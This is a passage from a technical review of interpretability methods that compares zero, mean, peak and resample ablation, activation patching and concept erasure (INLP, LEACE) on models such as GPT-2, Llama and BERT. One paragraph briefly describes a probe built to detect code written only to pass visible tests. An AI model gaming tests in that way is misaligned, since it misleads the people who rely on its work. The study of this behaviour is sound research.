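Li and Janson also used fitted constants to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The usual method adds random noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restores some of the original activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Noise leaves part of the information in place. When a constant was used instead of noise, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. This rise may be partly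 due to the fitting, because the constant is chosen to maximize recovery. But recovery from windows centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%, which fitting alone would not explain.

*Peak ablation* is an alternative that takes less compute because it needs no optimisation. It sets a neuron to its most common value, found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the fullest one. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* after finding that most neurons in attention heads have activations spread symmetrically around zero, but a minority have lopsided or two-peaked distributions. When they ablated a random half of the attention-head neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. It fell much further with activations from random text.

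The advantage did not hold in every model. In a vision transformer, zero, mean and peak ablation did about equally well. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak ablation was slightly better at 50% but worse at 90%, where it left an accuracy of 6.4%, compared with 10.5% for mean ablation and 11.2% for zero ablation.

### Zero against mean in recent studies

Many papers now use one of the two ablations as their main method and repeat a key experiment with the other. Agreement between the results is reassuring only if the two ablations change the activations of the model being studied differently. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream at some layer) that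 best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the mean activations were about 0.0001 or smaller, so the two ablations were in effect the same intervention. The means in GPT-2 often differed significantly from zero. The researchers don't report whether Gemma's did, so the reason for its lower correlation is unclear.

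They also used an unusual replacement value, which by their description is the average over all units in all layers rather than each unit's own mean. A unit that normally has a value of 5 would then be set to the network-wide average, which might be as unusual an input to later layers as zero. Near-perfect agreement in the five models therefore doesn't show that the units' own means are unimportant.

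Switching from zero to mean ablation changed the results for the random controls more than for the selected units. Averaged over models, the accuracy drop went from 7.61 to 7.88 points for the selected units and from 1.68 to 5.82 for randomly chosen ones. The selected units still mattered more, but the gap shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1. Most of this change probably came from Gemma and GPT-2, since the edit was nearly the same under both methods in five of the models. Correlating the zero and mean drops for the selected units can't reveal the smaller gap, because it leaves out the random controls.

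The number of ablated components also matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, selected for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, with standard deviations of about 6 across repeated runs. Accuracy on simple arithmetic fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points, and on general language tests by 1.0 point in both cases. Most of the effect therefore depends on how these heads vary with the input. But the researchers chose the heads using zero ablation, which may be why it had a slightly larger effect than mean ablation.

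When a researcher zero-ablates hundreds of heads at once, the effects of removing their average outputs add up. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for the heads that Llama models use to classify sentiment in Indonesian and four related local languages. They ran a knockout test, which ablates the selected heads, and a keep-only test, which ablates all the others. In the 3B model they selected about 52 of 672 heads, so the keep-only test ablated about 620. The table shows accuracy as a share of the full model's, averaged over the five languages.

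| Heads in the 3B model | Kept, others at mean | Kept, others at zero | Lost, heads at mean | Lost, heads at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 62.2% | 52.0% | 3.1% | −1.8% |

In the keep-only test with zero ablation, heads that the selection method had rated as irrelevant preserved more accuracy than the circuit, reversing the order of the first two rows. The circuit ranked first in the knockout test under both ablations, and Nur'aini and colleagues consider this test more diagnostic than the keep-only test when the replacement is zero. They describe zero ablation as the harsher edit, yet the circuit's knockout effect was roughly half as large under zero ablation as under the other ablation. The squared-change formula assumes a linear response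 and would have predicted the wrong direction here.

The keep-only scores also need a comparison with guessing, which gives an accuracy of about a third because there are three possible labels. The smaller 1B model scored only 39% in Buginese before any adaptation, so guessing alone would "preserve" about 85% of that accuracy.

Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation over a wider range of tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models, and measured how much removing each circuit reduced accuracy on its own task and the other five. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of single MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they scored the neurons. It rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when they kept only neurons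 that recurred across at least 75% of a task's examples, which made the circuits much smaller.

Their main conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt that task barely more than removing another task's circuit, whereas neuron circuits were specific to their tasks. But how specific the neuron circuits appeared depended on the ablation. With zero ablation, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. With mean ablation, the gap was 36.1 points. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, it grew from 19.9 points with zero ablation to 32.2 with mean ablation.

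The choice of reference set may explain this. Li and Subramani took means over altered prompts from the task being tested, separately for each token position. These means still contain whatever the prompts share, such as their format. This shared information therefore stayed in place when they ablated another task's neurons, which would reduce the collateral damage and widen the gap. A mean over general text would have removed more of the shared information.

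### When a mean-ablation check is informative

Repeating a zero-ablation experiment with mean ablation tests something new only if the mean activations are far from zero relative to their spread. Researchers can compute this ratio, μ/σ, for each component from unedited runs before ablating anything. If the ratio is small for every component, a different kind of replacement would be a better check. If it is large and zero and mean ablation still agree, the component's variation probably accounts for the effect. If zero ablation causes a large drop in performance that disappears under mean ablation, this suggests that the component makes a constant contribution, as massive activations do. If neither ablation has an effect, later layers may have compensated for the loss.

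Mean ablation is most useful as a check on components whose removal harms performance on many kinds of task. Bair and colleagues found several "universal" heads in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing one of them lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general language tests, and the model began to repeat itself. They suggest that these heads support core functions needed for coherent language. One universal head attends overwhelmingly to the token that marks the start of the text, which is also where massive activations occur. These heads might perform an essential computation on each input, or they might supply a nearly constant vector that later layers need. Mean ablation could distinguish these explanations, but Bair and colleagues report it only for the mathematics heads.

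## Replacing activations with those from another input

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a second prompt, called the donor. The replacement is always a value the model really produces, but unlike a constant, it carries information about the donor and can push the model towards the donor's answer.

### A swap, step by step

In the earlier example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the donor is "The Louvre is in", and the output measure is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". A researcher would use the following steps to find out what one attention head contributes at the last token.

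1. Run the model on the donor and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference, say +3.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, say +1, and subtract it from the first.

The effect is 2. If an unedited run on the donor gives −3, the two prompts differ by 6, and swapping this head accounts for a third of that difference. Swapping the whole residual stream at every position would account for all of it, because the run would be identical to the donor's from that layer on. The shares for individual heads need not add up to one, because heads interact.

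Token positions in the two prompts have to correspond, so researchers usually write pairs with the same length in tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer, and then moving to smaller ones. A swap can also replace only a learned subspace of an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a swap may succeed through a direction the model wasn't using.

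### The donor sets the question

A swap tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above name a landmark and call for its city. A head that signals that a city should come next writes nearly the same vector on both, so swapping its output has no effect, even if the model needs it. With "The Colosseum was built by" as the donor, the landmark stays the same but the prompt calls for a builder instead of a city, so this head would now show an effect and a head that carries only the landmark's identity would not. If the donor is a passage of random text, almost everything differs, so an effect shows that the head matters but reveals little about what it carries.

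The same thing happens in real circuits. In the naming task from the previous section, the giver's name occurs twice in the prompt, and the right answer is the name that occurs only once. One kind of donor exchanges the two names. Another, called pABC, uses three different names, so that no name occurs twice. GPT-2 small has four induction heads that help it detect the repeated name. With pABC donors, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of these heads had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads in the model. With exchanged names, none of the four ranked in the top 26, which is the size of the published circuit. Exchanging the names still leaves one of them repeated, so that donor can't be used to test how the model detects repetition.

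Early work often corrupted the prompt with Gaussian noise instead of choosing a donor. Li and Janson modified this method in their work on factual recall. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping in different tokens on several tasks, including factual recall and the naming task. The two methods could identify different components as important. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping tokens because noise can put the network into states that it never reaches on real text. Noise also makes the question vaguer, since a noisy token doesn't stand for any particular alternative.

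### Damaging a clean run and restoring a damaged one

Swaps can go in both directions, as described in the section on response curves. Noising (damaging) puts a donor activation into the original run, and denoising (restoring) puts an original activation into the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda's two imagined circuits show how the results can differ. The AND circuit needs both components, A and B, and the OR circuit needs only either one. Both components have the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the donor prompt.

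| Circuit | Original run | Original run, A damaged | Donor run | Donor run, A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Damaging A reveals its role in the AND circuit but not in the OR circuit, where B alone is enough to produce the output. Restoring A reveals its role only in the OR circuit, because the AND circuit also needs B. The interaction term is the damaging effect minus the restoring effect, which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

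In GPT-2 small, the difference between the effects of restoring and damaging a head can be almost as large as the effect itself. Name mover heads copy the right name into the output. With pABC donors, restoring one of them (head 9 in layer 9) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Damaging the same head lowered it by only 0.29, ranking it 12th. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring, and between 15th and 128th by damaging. All nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by damaging, but only one did by restoring. Restoring one of these heads in a run without a repeated name supplies almost none of the information the rest of the circuit needs.

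Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe damaging a component as the current default for measuring its importance. A researcher who only damaged components would rate the strongest name mover as a minor part of the circuit, and one who only restored them would leave out most of the components that determine which name the name movers copy. Running both tests takes one extra pass per component and shows where their results differ.

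But a negative gap doesn't identify the component that provides the backup. Three of the four backup heads had negative gaps, as in an OR circuit, yet their effects hardly changed when the researchers also damaged the name movers. The fourth had a gap close to zero, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 with the name movers damaged. Testing whether two components back each other up requires damaging both in the same run.

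Adding up the effects of damaging single heads can fail to predict the effect of damaging a group. Damaging the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but damaging all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Damaging the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit carried donor activations, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name.

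Single swaps can't settle such questions even in principle, according to Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose component B reads from component A, each summarised by one number. If a researcher replaces A and lets B recompute, B moves along a line, b = ma + c. If the researcher replaces B, A stays at its original value a₀. Every state that either experiment reaches lies on one of these two lines, and the expression

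(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Any multiple of it could therefore be part of the true response, and no single swap would detect it. Replacing A and B together reaches states off the lines. In real models the states scatter around the lines, so single swaps do provide some evidence, but it is weak. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, an interaction of this form was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed together.

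Kadu and colleagues then directly tested one connection in the naming circuit, from a head that suppresses the repeated name to a name mover that reads from it. They changed the first head and checked whether a fixed change in the name mover's output still had the same effect. In the median run, that effect changed by 2.6% of its typical size. This doesn't contradict the large interactions above, because many of those could arise when a later head recomputes its output from altered input, and here the name mover's output was fixed. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Path patching, a related technique, sends the replaced activation to only one later component and can show whether A acts on the output directly or through B.

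### Interactions grow with the distance to the donor

The gap between the two directions is small when the prompts are similar, as explained in the section on response curves. To see how this gap grows, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six heads of the naming circuit and gradually moved each one's activation from its original value to its donor value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign depended on the head's role, and was negative for the strongest name mover and positive for a head that suppresses the repeated name.

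The choice of donor also affects how closely the results of damaging and restoring agree. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.919 when the donor prompt exchanged the names, and 0.509 with pABC donors. Similar prompts make the two directions agree more, but they also leave more of the circuit untested. Exchanging the names, for example, hides the induction heads, so agreement between the directions does not show that an experiment has found every important part.

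Interactions are also rare in the artificial networks that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or pair of inputs. A method can recover the circuits in these transformers perfectly and still miss backup heads in a trained model.

### The case for resampling and the main objection

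Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) made an influential case for resampling in *Causal scrubbing: a method for rigorously testing interpretability hypotheses*, which proposes a way to test explanations of a network. An explanation of a network implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given component. If a head responds only to whether the subject of a sentence is plural, its activation on one sentence with a plural subject should work as well as its activation on any other. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the explanation allows, with donors drawn at random, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If performance falls, the explanation has left out something the model uses.

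Chan and colleagues objected to zero and mean ablation because they take the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way, with unpredictable effects on performance. Resampling preserves the distribution of a component's activations, including the spread that mean ablation removes. However, combining a donor activation with the rest of the original run may still produce a state that is new to the model, so resampling only reduces the problem.

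Resampling can also reveal that a circuit is less complete than it seems. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined published circuits, including one for recalling which sport an athlete plays. That circuit's published score was measured with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and it fell to zero when they resampled those parts instead. Averages over similar prompts can still contain information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a sport, whereas resampled activations can contain information about a different athlete's sport. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers had not set out to find a full circuit, so the zero is not evidence against their claims. The drop does show how much a score can depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit.

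The same example illustrates the main objection to resampling. If the parts outside a circuit push the output towards a different sport, the circuit has to overcome that push, which is harder than working without those parts. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference for "Rome" over "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, and −1 on the Louvre prompt. Removing the head's information would lower the difference by 1, but swapping in its Louvre activation lowers it by 2. The extra drop of 1 is a push towards "Paris", which is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

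Swapping in activations from a donor input pushes the model toward the donor's answer, and this affects benchmark scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scored circuits by how often the model still ranked the original answer above the donor's when everything outside the circuit was replaced. For nearly empty circuits, this share is near 0 under swapping, because the model gives the donor's answer, and near 0.5 under zeroing, because zeroing favors neither answer. A circuit that keeps the original answer on half of the prompts therefore does better than a nearly empty one under swapping, but not under zeroing.

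For a linear response and a donor independent of the original, the average squared change in output, in the notation of the previous section, is

resample ablation: 2·s²·σ²

This is twice the value for mean ablation. The original and donor activations both vary around the mean, so their difference has twice the variance of either. Resampling therefore appears twice as disruptive as mean ablation even for a component that does nothing unusual.

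### Swapping and zeroing the same component

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turned the difference between swapping and zeroing into a measure of what a component does. Their output Y is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For each component they calculated

S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2·Var(Y))

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2·Var(Y))

δ = S_swap − S_zero

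where Y_swap and Y_zero are the outputs after each edit. Dividing by twice the variance follows the Sobol index, a standard measure of how much of an output's variation depends on one input.

They interpret a positive δ as a sign that the component carries content, because the wrong information does more harm than none. A negative δ suggests that the component supports the computation in some more general way, because removing its activation does more harm than replacing it with one from another prompt.

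The main test used factual prompts and GPT-2 small, which has 24 components, one attention block and one MLP in each of its 12 layers. The edits applied only at the last token. Each of the 500 prompt pairs consisted of an original and a donor from the ten prompts most similar to it in Y and in how much each layer contributed directly to the answer.

The first MLP ranked 1st of the 24 components under swapping, but 9th under zero ablation, 11th by a score for direct contributions to the logits, and 13th by a gradient-based score. Its S_swap was 2.31 times its S_zero, and δ was 0.103. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but the right answer dropped from 1st to 95th place when the first MLP's activation was replaced with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Guo, Du and Chen conclude that the first MLP carries content that standard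 importance scores understate.

The first MLP's role depended on the task. On the naming task, its δ was −0.122, while the attention block in layer 9 had a δ of +0.446. They interpret this to mean that the same MLP carries content when the model recalls facts and supports the computation when the model picks a name.

The scores for other replacements at the same two components, on the factual prompts, complicate this reading.

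| Replacement | First MLP | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Prompt from the naming task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The last two rows come from a repeat run in which similar donors scored 0.170 and 0.038. The zero scores follow from the reported differences.

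The first MLP also ranks first of the 24 components under mean ablation, so deletion can reveal its importance too. Its squared effect under zeroing is more than eight times that of the attention block, which is hard to reconcile with 9th place. This is probably because the rankings use different statistics. In a later test, Guo, Du and Chen order components for zero ablation by the average drop in Y, in which increases and decreases cancel. If zeroing a component raised Y by 2 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 2 on the other half, the average drop would be 0 but the average squared change would be 4. If the 9th place rests on the same average, some or all of the jump from 9th to 1st comes from squaring the effects rather than from swapping activations.

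The ratio of 2.31 also needs a baseline. Dividing the linear formula for resampling by the one for zero ablation, s²·(σ² + μ²), gives

S_swap / S_zero = 2 / (1 + (μ/σ)²)

so a component with a mean of zero scores 2 whatever it does, and δ is positive whenever σ is larger than |μ|. Guo, Du and Chen derive an equivalent result, with σ and μ measured along the direction that affects the output. In this model, "carrying content" means only that the component's output varies more than its average departs from zero. That is useful to know, but a ratio near 2 is no evidence that wrong information does some special kind of harm.

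They checked δ by using the mean in place of zero, and it stayed positive for both components. A linear response guarantees this, because swapping has twice the squared effect of mean ablation. More surprisingly, mean ablation changed the output more than zeroing did, although they describe mean ablation as the gentler edit. If the response were linear, zeroing would change the output at least as much as mean ablation. The difference is within the margin of error for the first MLP but not for the attention block, so the attention block's response must be nonlinear, and δ loses its simple interpretation there.

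A second experiment, which compared swaps only with other swaps, gives better evidence about content. Guo, Du and Chen used donors that shared the original's subject (such as a person), its relation (such as citizenship), or neither, with 141 pairs of each kind. For the first MLP, S_swap was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. For the attention block in layer 9, a donor with the same subject reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while one with the same relation made little difference. The first MLP therefore responds mostly to the relation in the prompt, and the later attention block to the subject. The choice of statistic and the factor of two cannot explain this reversal, because both are the same throughout.

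The effect of swapping the first MLP varies widely between relations, though. S_swap was 0.93 on prompts about ownership, like the Yahoo example, but at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations with enough prompts to test. Later layers, mainly the MLPs, turn the wrong relation into a wrong answer. When the researchers swapped the first MLP but held the late attention and MLP blocks at their original outputs, 82% of the squared change in the output disappeared.

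To test the rankings, they kept only the two highest-ranked components from each and zeroed the other 22 at the last token. The intact model chose the right answer over a wrong one 91.2% of the time. Accuracy was 70.0% with the pair chosen by swapping and 57.4% with the pair chosen by zeroing, slightly below the 59.5% average for random pairs. With four components the zeroing ranking did a little better (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two were equal. The swap ranking did better for the smallest set, but the rankings again used different measures, squared changes for swapping and average drops for zeroing. A zero-ablation ranking by squared change might also have put the first MLP near the top.

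### Methods tuned to one replacement

The choice of replacement can also affect how well gradient-based methods predict a component's importance. Arora and colleagues compared several of these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and some additional tasks. Each method ranks a model's components. The test then keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest, and measures how well the original behaviour is preserved. When the replacements came from a donor input, methods that average the gradient along the path between the donor's activation and the original did well. When the replacements were zeros, these methods did much worse, and a method that modifies how gradients pass through attention clearly outperformed one that averages over random points on the path. Their own method, which learns a ranking by trying out many sets of components, did well in both settings.

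They don't explain why gradient estimates are less accurate for deletions than for swaps. Zero may be further from the original activation than a similar prompt's activation is, in which case curvature would cause larger errors in the estimate. A gradient method's success at predicting swaps is therefore weak evidence that it will predict deletions, and a researcher who plans to zero components should validate the method with zeros.

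## Projecting a direction out of the activations

For a direction d of length 1, projection-out is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Projecting d = (1, 0) out of h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Projecting it out of h = (−3, 4) also gives (0, 4), but by adding 3 along d instead of subtracting 3.

Projecting out a direction can have a very different effect from zeroing the SAE feature with that direction. Suppose an SAE has a feature A with direction (1, 0) and a feature B with direction (0.6, 0.8). If only B is active, at strength 5, the activation is again (3, 4). Zeroing A changes nothing, because its strength is already 0. Projecting out A's direction removes 3 units, all of which came from B.

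The SAE's error term can also hold most of the signal along d. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction of the activation contributed 26% of the probe's output, and the error term contributed the other 74%. Removing the SAE features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activation. Projecting out the probe's direction would have removed the signal from both.

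### Removing one part amplifies the rest

If the normalisation before the next block divides each vector by its length, the original vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the edited vector (0, 4) becomes (0, 1). The edit didn't change the second coordinate, but after normalisation it is 1 instead of 0.8. Removing the first coordinate therefore also amplifies the rest of the activation. If the researcher instead sets the first coordinate to a mean of 2, the vector (2, 4) becomes (0.447, 0.894), so the second coordinate rises less.

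If d accounts for a share p of the squared length, the rest of the activation grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.36 and the growth is 25%. For a direction that accounts for 1% of the squared length, the growth is only 0.5%.

This side effect tends to hide the importance of whatever the researcher removed, because the remaining components partly make up for the loss. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats it as a form of self-repair. Researchers can test for it by holding the normalisation statistics at their values from the unedited run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this control while searching GPT-2 small for the name movers' backup heads. Freezing the scale raised the score for identifying these heads from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so normalisation had been obscuring the backups rather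 than creating them.

Another control keeps the vector's length roughly constant. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, projected out the direction of the average residual stream in the language model Phi-2. This average makes up at least a third of the stream's length, so removing it should amplify the rest by roughly 6–11%. At layer 10, the share of MLP neurons with an activation above 0.5 rose from about 1% to 10%. Tuomi then moved the removed component onto a random direction instead of deleting it. The share still rose by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 8.4 under plain removal on the same documents, so amplification explains little of the effect.

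### Removing to zero or to a mean

The affine version of projection-out sets the component along d to its average instead of zero:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

where μ is the mean activation over a reference set. The two versions differ by the constant vector (μ·d)d. As with zero and mean ablation of whole components, this matters when the average is large relative to the spread, here that of h·d.

Tuomi's direction is an extreme case. In the normalised input to the layer-8 MLP, the component along the mean direction had a standard deviation of only 12% of its average. Projecting out this direction therefore removes mostly a constant, which Tuomi interprets as a reference level that keeps neurons inactive by default. Affine removal would leave the constant in place, so a researcher who used only that method would probably miss the constant's function. A researcher who used only plain removal might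 mistake the constant for information about the input.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives another reason to use the affine version, which is that plain removal may leave an activation at a point that isn't meaningful. It describes one model that produced nonsense after plain removal.

The choice of reference set also matters. Suppose activations average 5 along d when a concept is present and 1 when it is absent. Setting the component along d to 1 makes an input look, in that direction, like a typical input without the concept. Setting it to 0 goes below that typical value, and setting it to the overall mean leaves it between the two groups' averages.

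### From repeated projection to amnesic probing

A concept can affect more than one direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

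One round of projection is often not enough. Suppose the average activations of two groups differ by (2, 1), but the classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projection removes that coordinate, but the averages still differ by (0, 1), which the next classifier can use.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because its input included the words it had to predict.

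| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT accuracy, random directions removed | BERT accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
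| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to BERT, though six points are too few to rule out a correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't imply importance, because probes detected them easily but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations, but their random control weakens the evidence for this. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy by 87 points, only 5 more than removing the same number of dimensions at random. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% under both removals. The evidence that BERT needs broad part of speech is much stronger, because removing it lowered accuracy by 28 points more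 than the random control did.

Even there, the control matches the number of directions but not the size of the edit. Directions that a classifier selects may carry far more of an activation's variation than random ones. To match the size as well, Tuomi's control subtracts the same amount along a random direction as the real edit subtracts along the chosen one. At layer 10, this control raised the share of active neurons by only 0.15 points.

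### LEACE, the smallest sufficient edit

Hiding a concept from linear classifiers doesn't require removing hundreds of directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For a concept with two values, projecting out the one direction between the two class means is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

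Among all affine edits that equalise the means, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average squared change. For a two-valued concept it is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which this form assumes is invertible. Like projection-out, LEACE subtracts a multiple of one direction. But it takes correlations between coordinates into account when it calculates how much to subtract.

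Suppose an activation has two coordinates with mean 0, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the concept affects only the first. Projection-out turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). LEACE turns it into (3.2, 4), because it replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. This prediction has the same mean in both classes because the second coordinate does. On average, the squared change under LEACE is 36% as large as under projection-out.

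*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that projecting out the difference in means is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. Real activations don't usually meet these conditions.

The choice between INLP and LEACE changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. If LEACE is the more accurate test, a researcher using only INLP would have placed BERT's use of part of speech in the wrong half of the network.

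Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier projection method that neither preserves the mean nor adjusts for correlations. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
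| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

With SAL, LLaMA-7B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.90. With LEACE, it did much better than this baseline. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have overstated the importance of part of speech. SAL adjusts for neither the mean nor the correlations, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap. The researchers made the edits just after normalisation, so amplification at the edited input doesn't explain the gap.

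When Gaintseva and colleagues compared plain and affine edits, the affine edit preserved unrelated concepts better, but only at strengths far beyond simple removal. They used h − β(h·s)s, where s is the concept's direction, β = 1 removes the component along s and β = 2 reverses it. They wanted to make Llama-2-7B-chat helpful instead of toxic without affecting four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics. The score for those concepts was 8.46 out of 10 before the edit. At β = 3, it was 8.45 with the plain edit and 8.47 with the affine one. At β = 5, the plain edit reduced it to 3.11, while the affine one left it at 8.47.

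*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, so a linear classifier may still find the concept within a subgroup. For example, if a coordinate is higher for plural nouns than for singular nouns, but lower for plural verbs than for singular verbs, the differences can cancel in the overall means. Equal means also don't prevent a linear score from ranking one class above the other. Suppose the score is always 0 in class A, while in class B it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but A scores higher than B in 75% of comparisons. Later layers are nonlinear and could use such differences, so a model may still rely on a concept even if LEACE has no effect.

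### One layer or every layer

Later layers can also restore what an edit removes. After Elazar and colleagues removed broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6–13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from a later layer, accuracy fell by 17–46 points.

Many researchers therefore project out a direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this to study a failure it calls derailing, taking a direction from layer 40 and projecting it out at all 80 layers of a language model. In two sets of 50 responses, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. When a random direction was removed instead, 19 and 23 responses derailed, although the wording changed in 42 and 44. The control therefore had some effect, but the activations may still have had a much smaller component along the random direction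 than along the chosen one.

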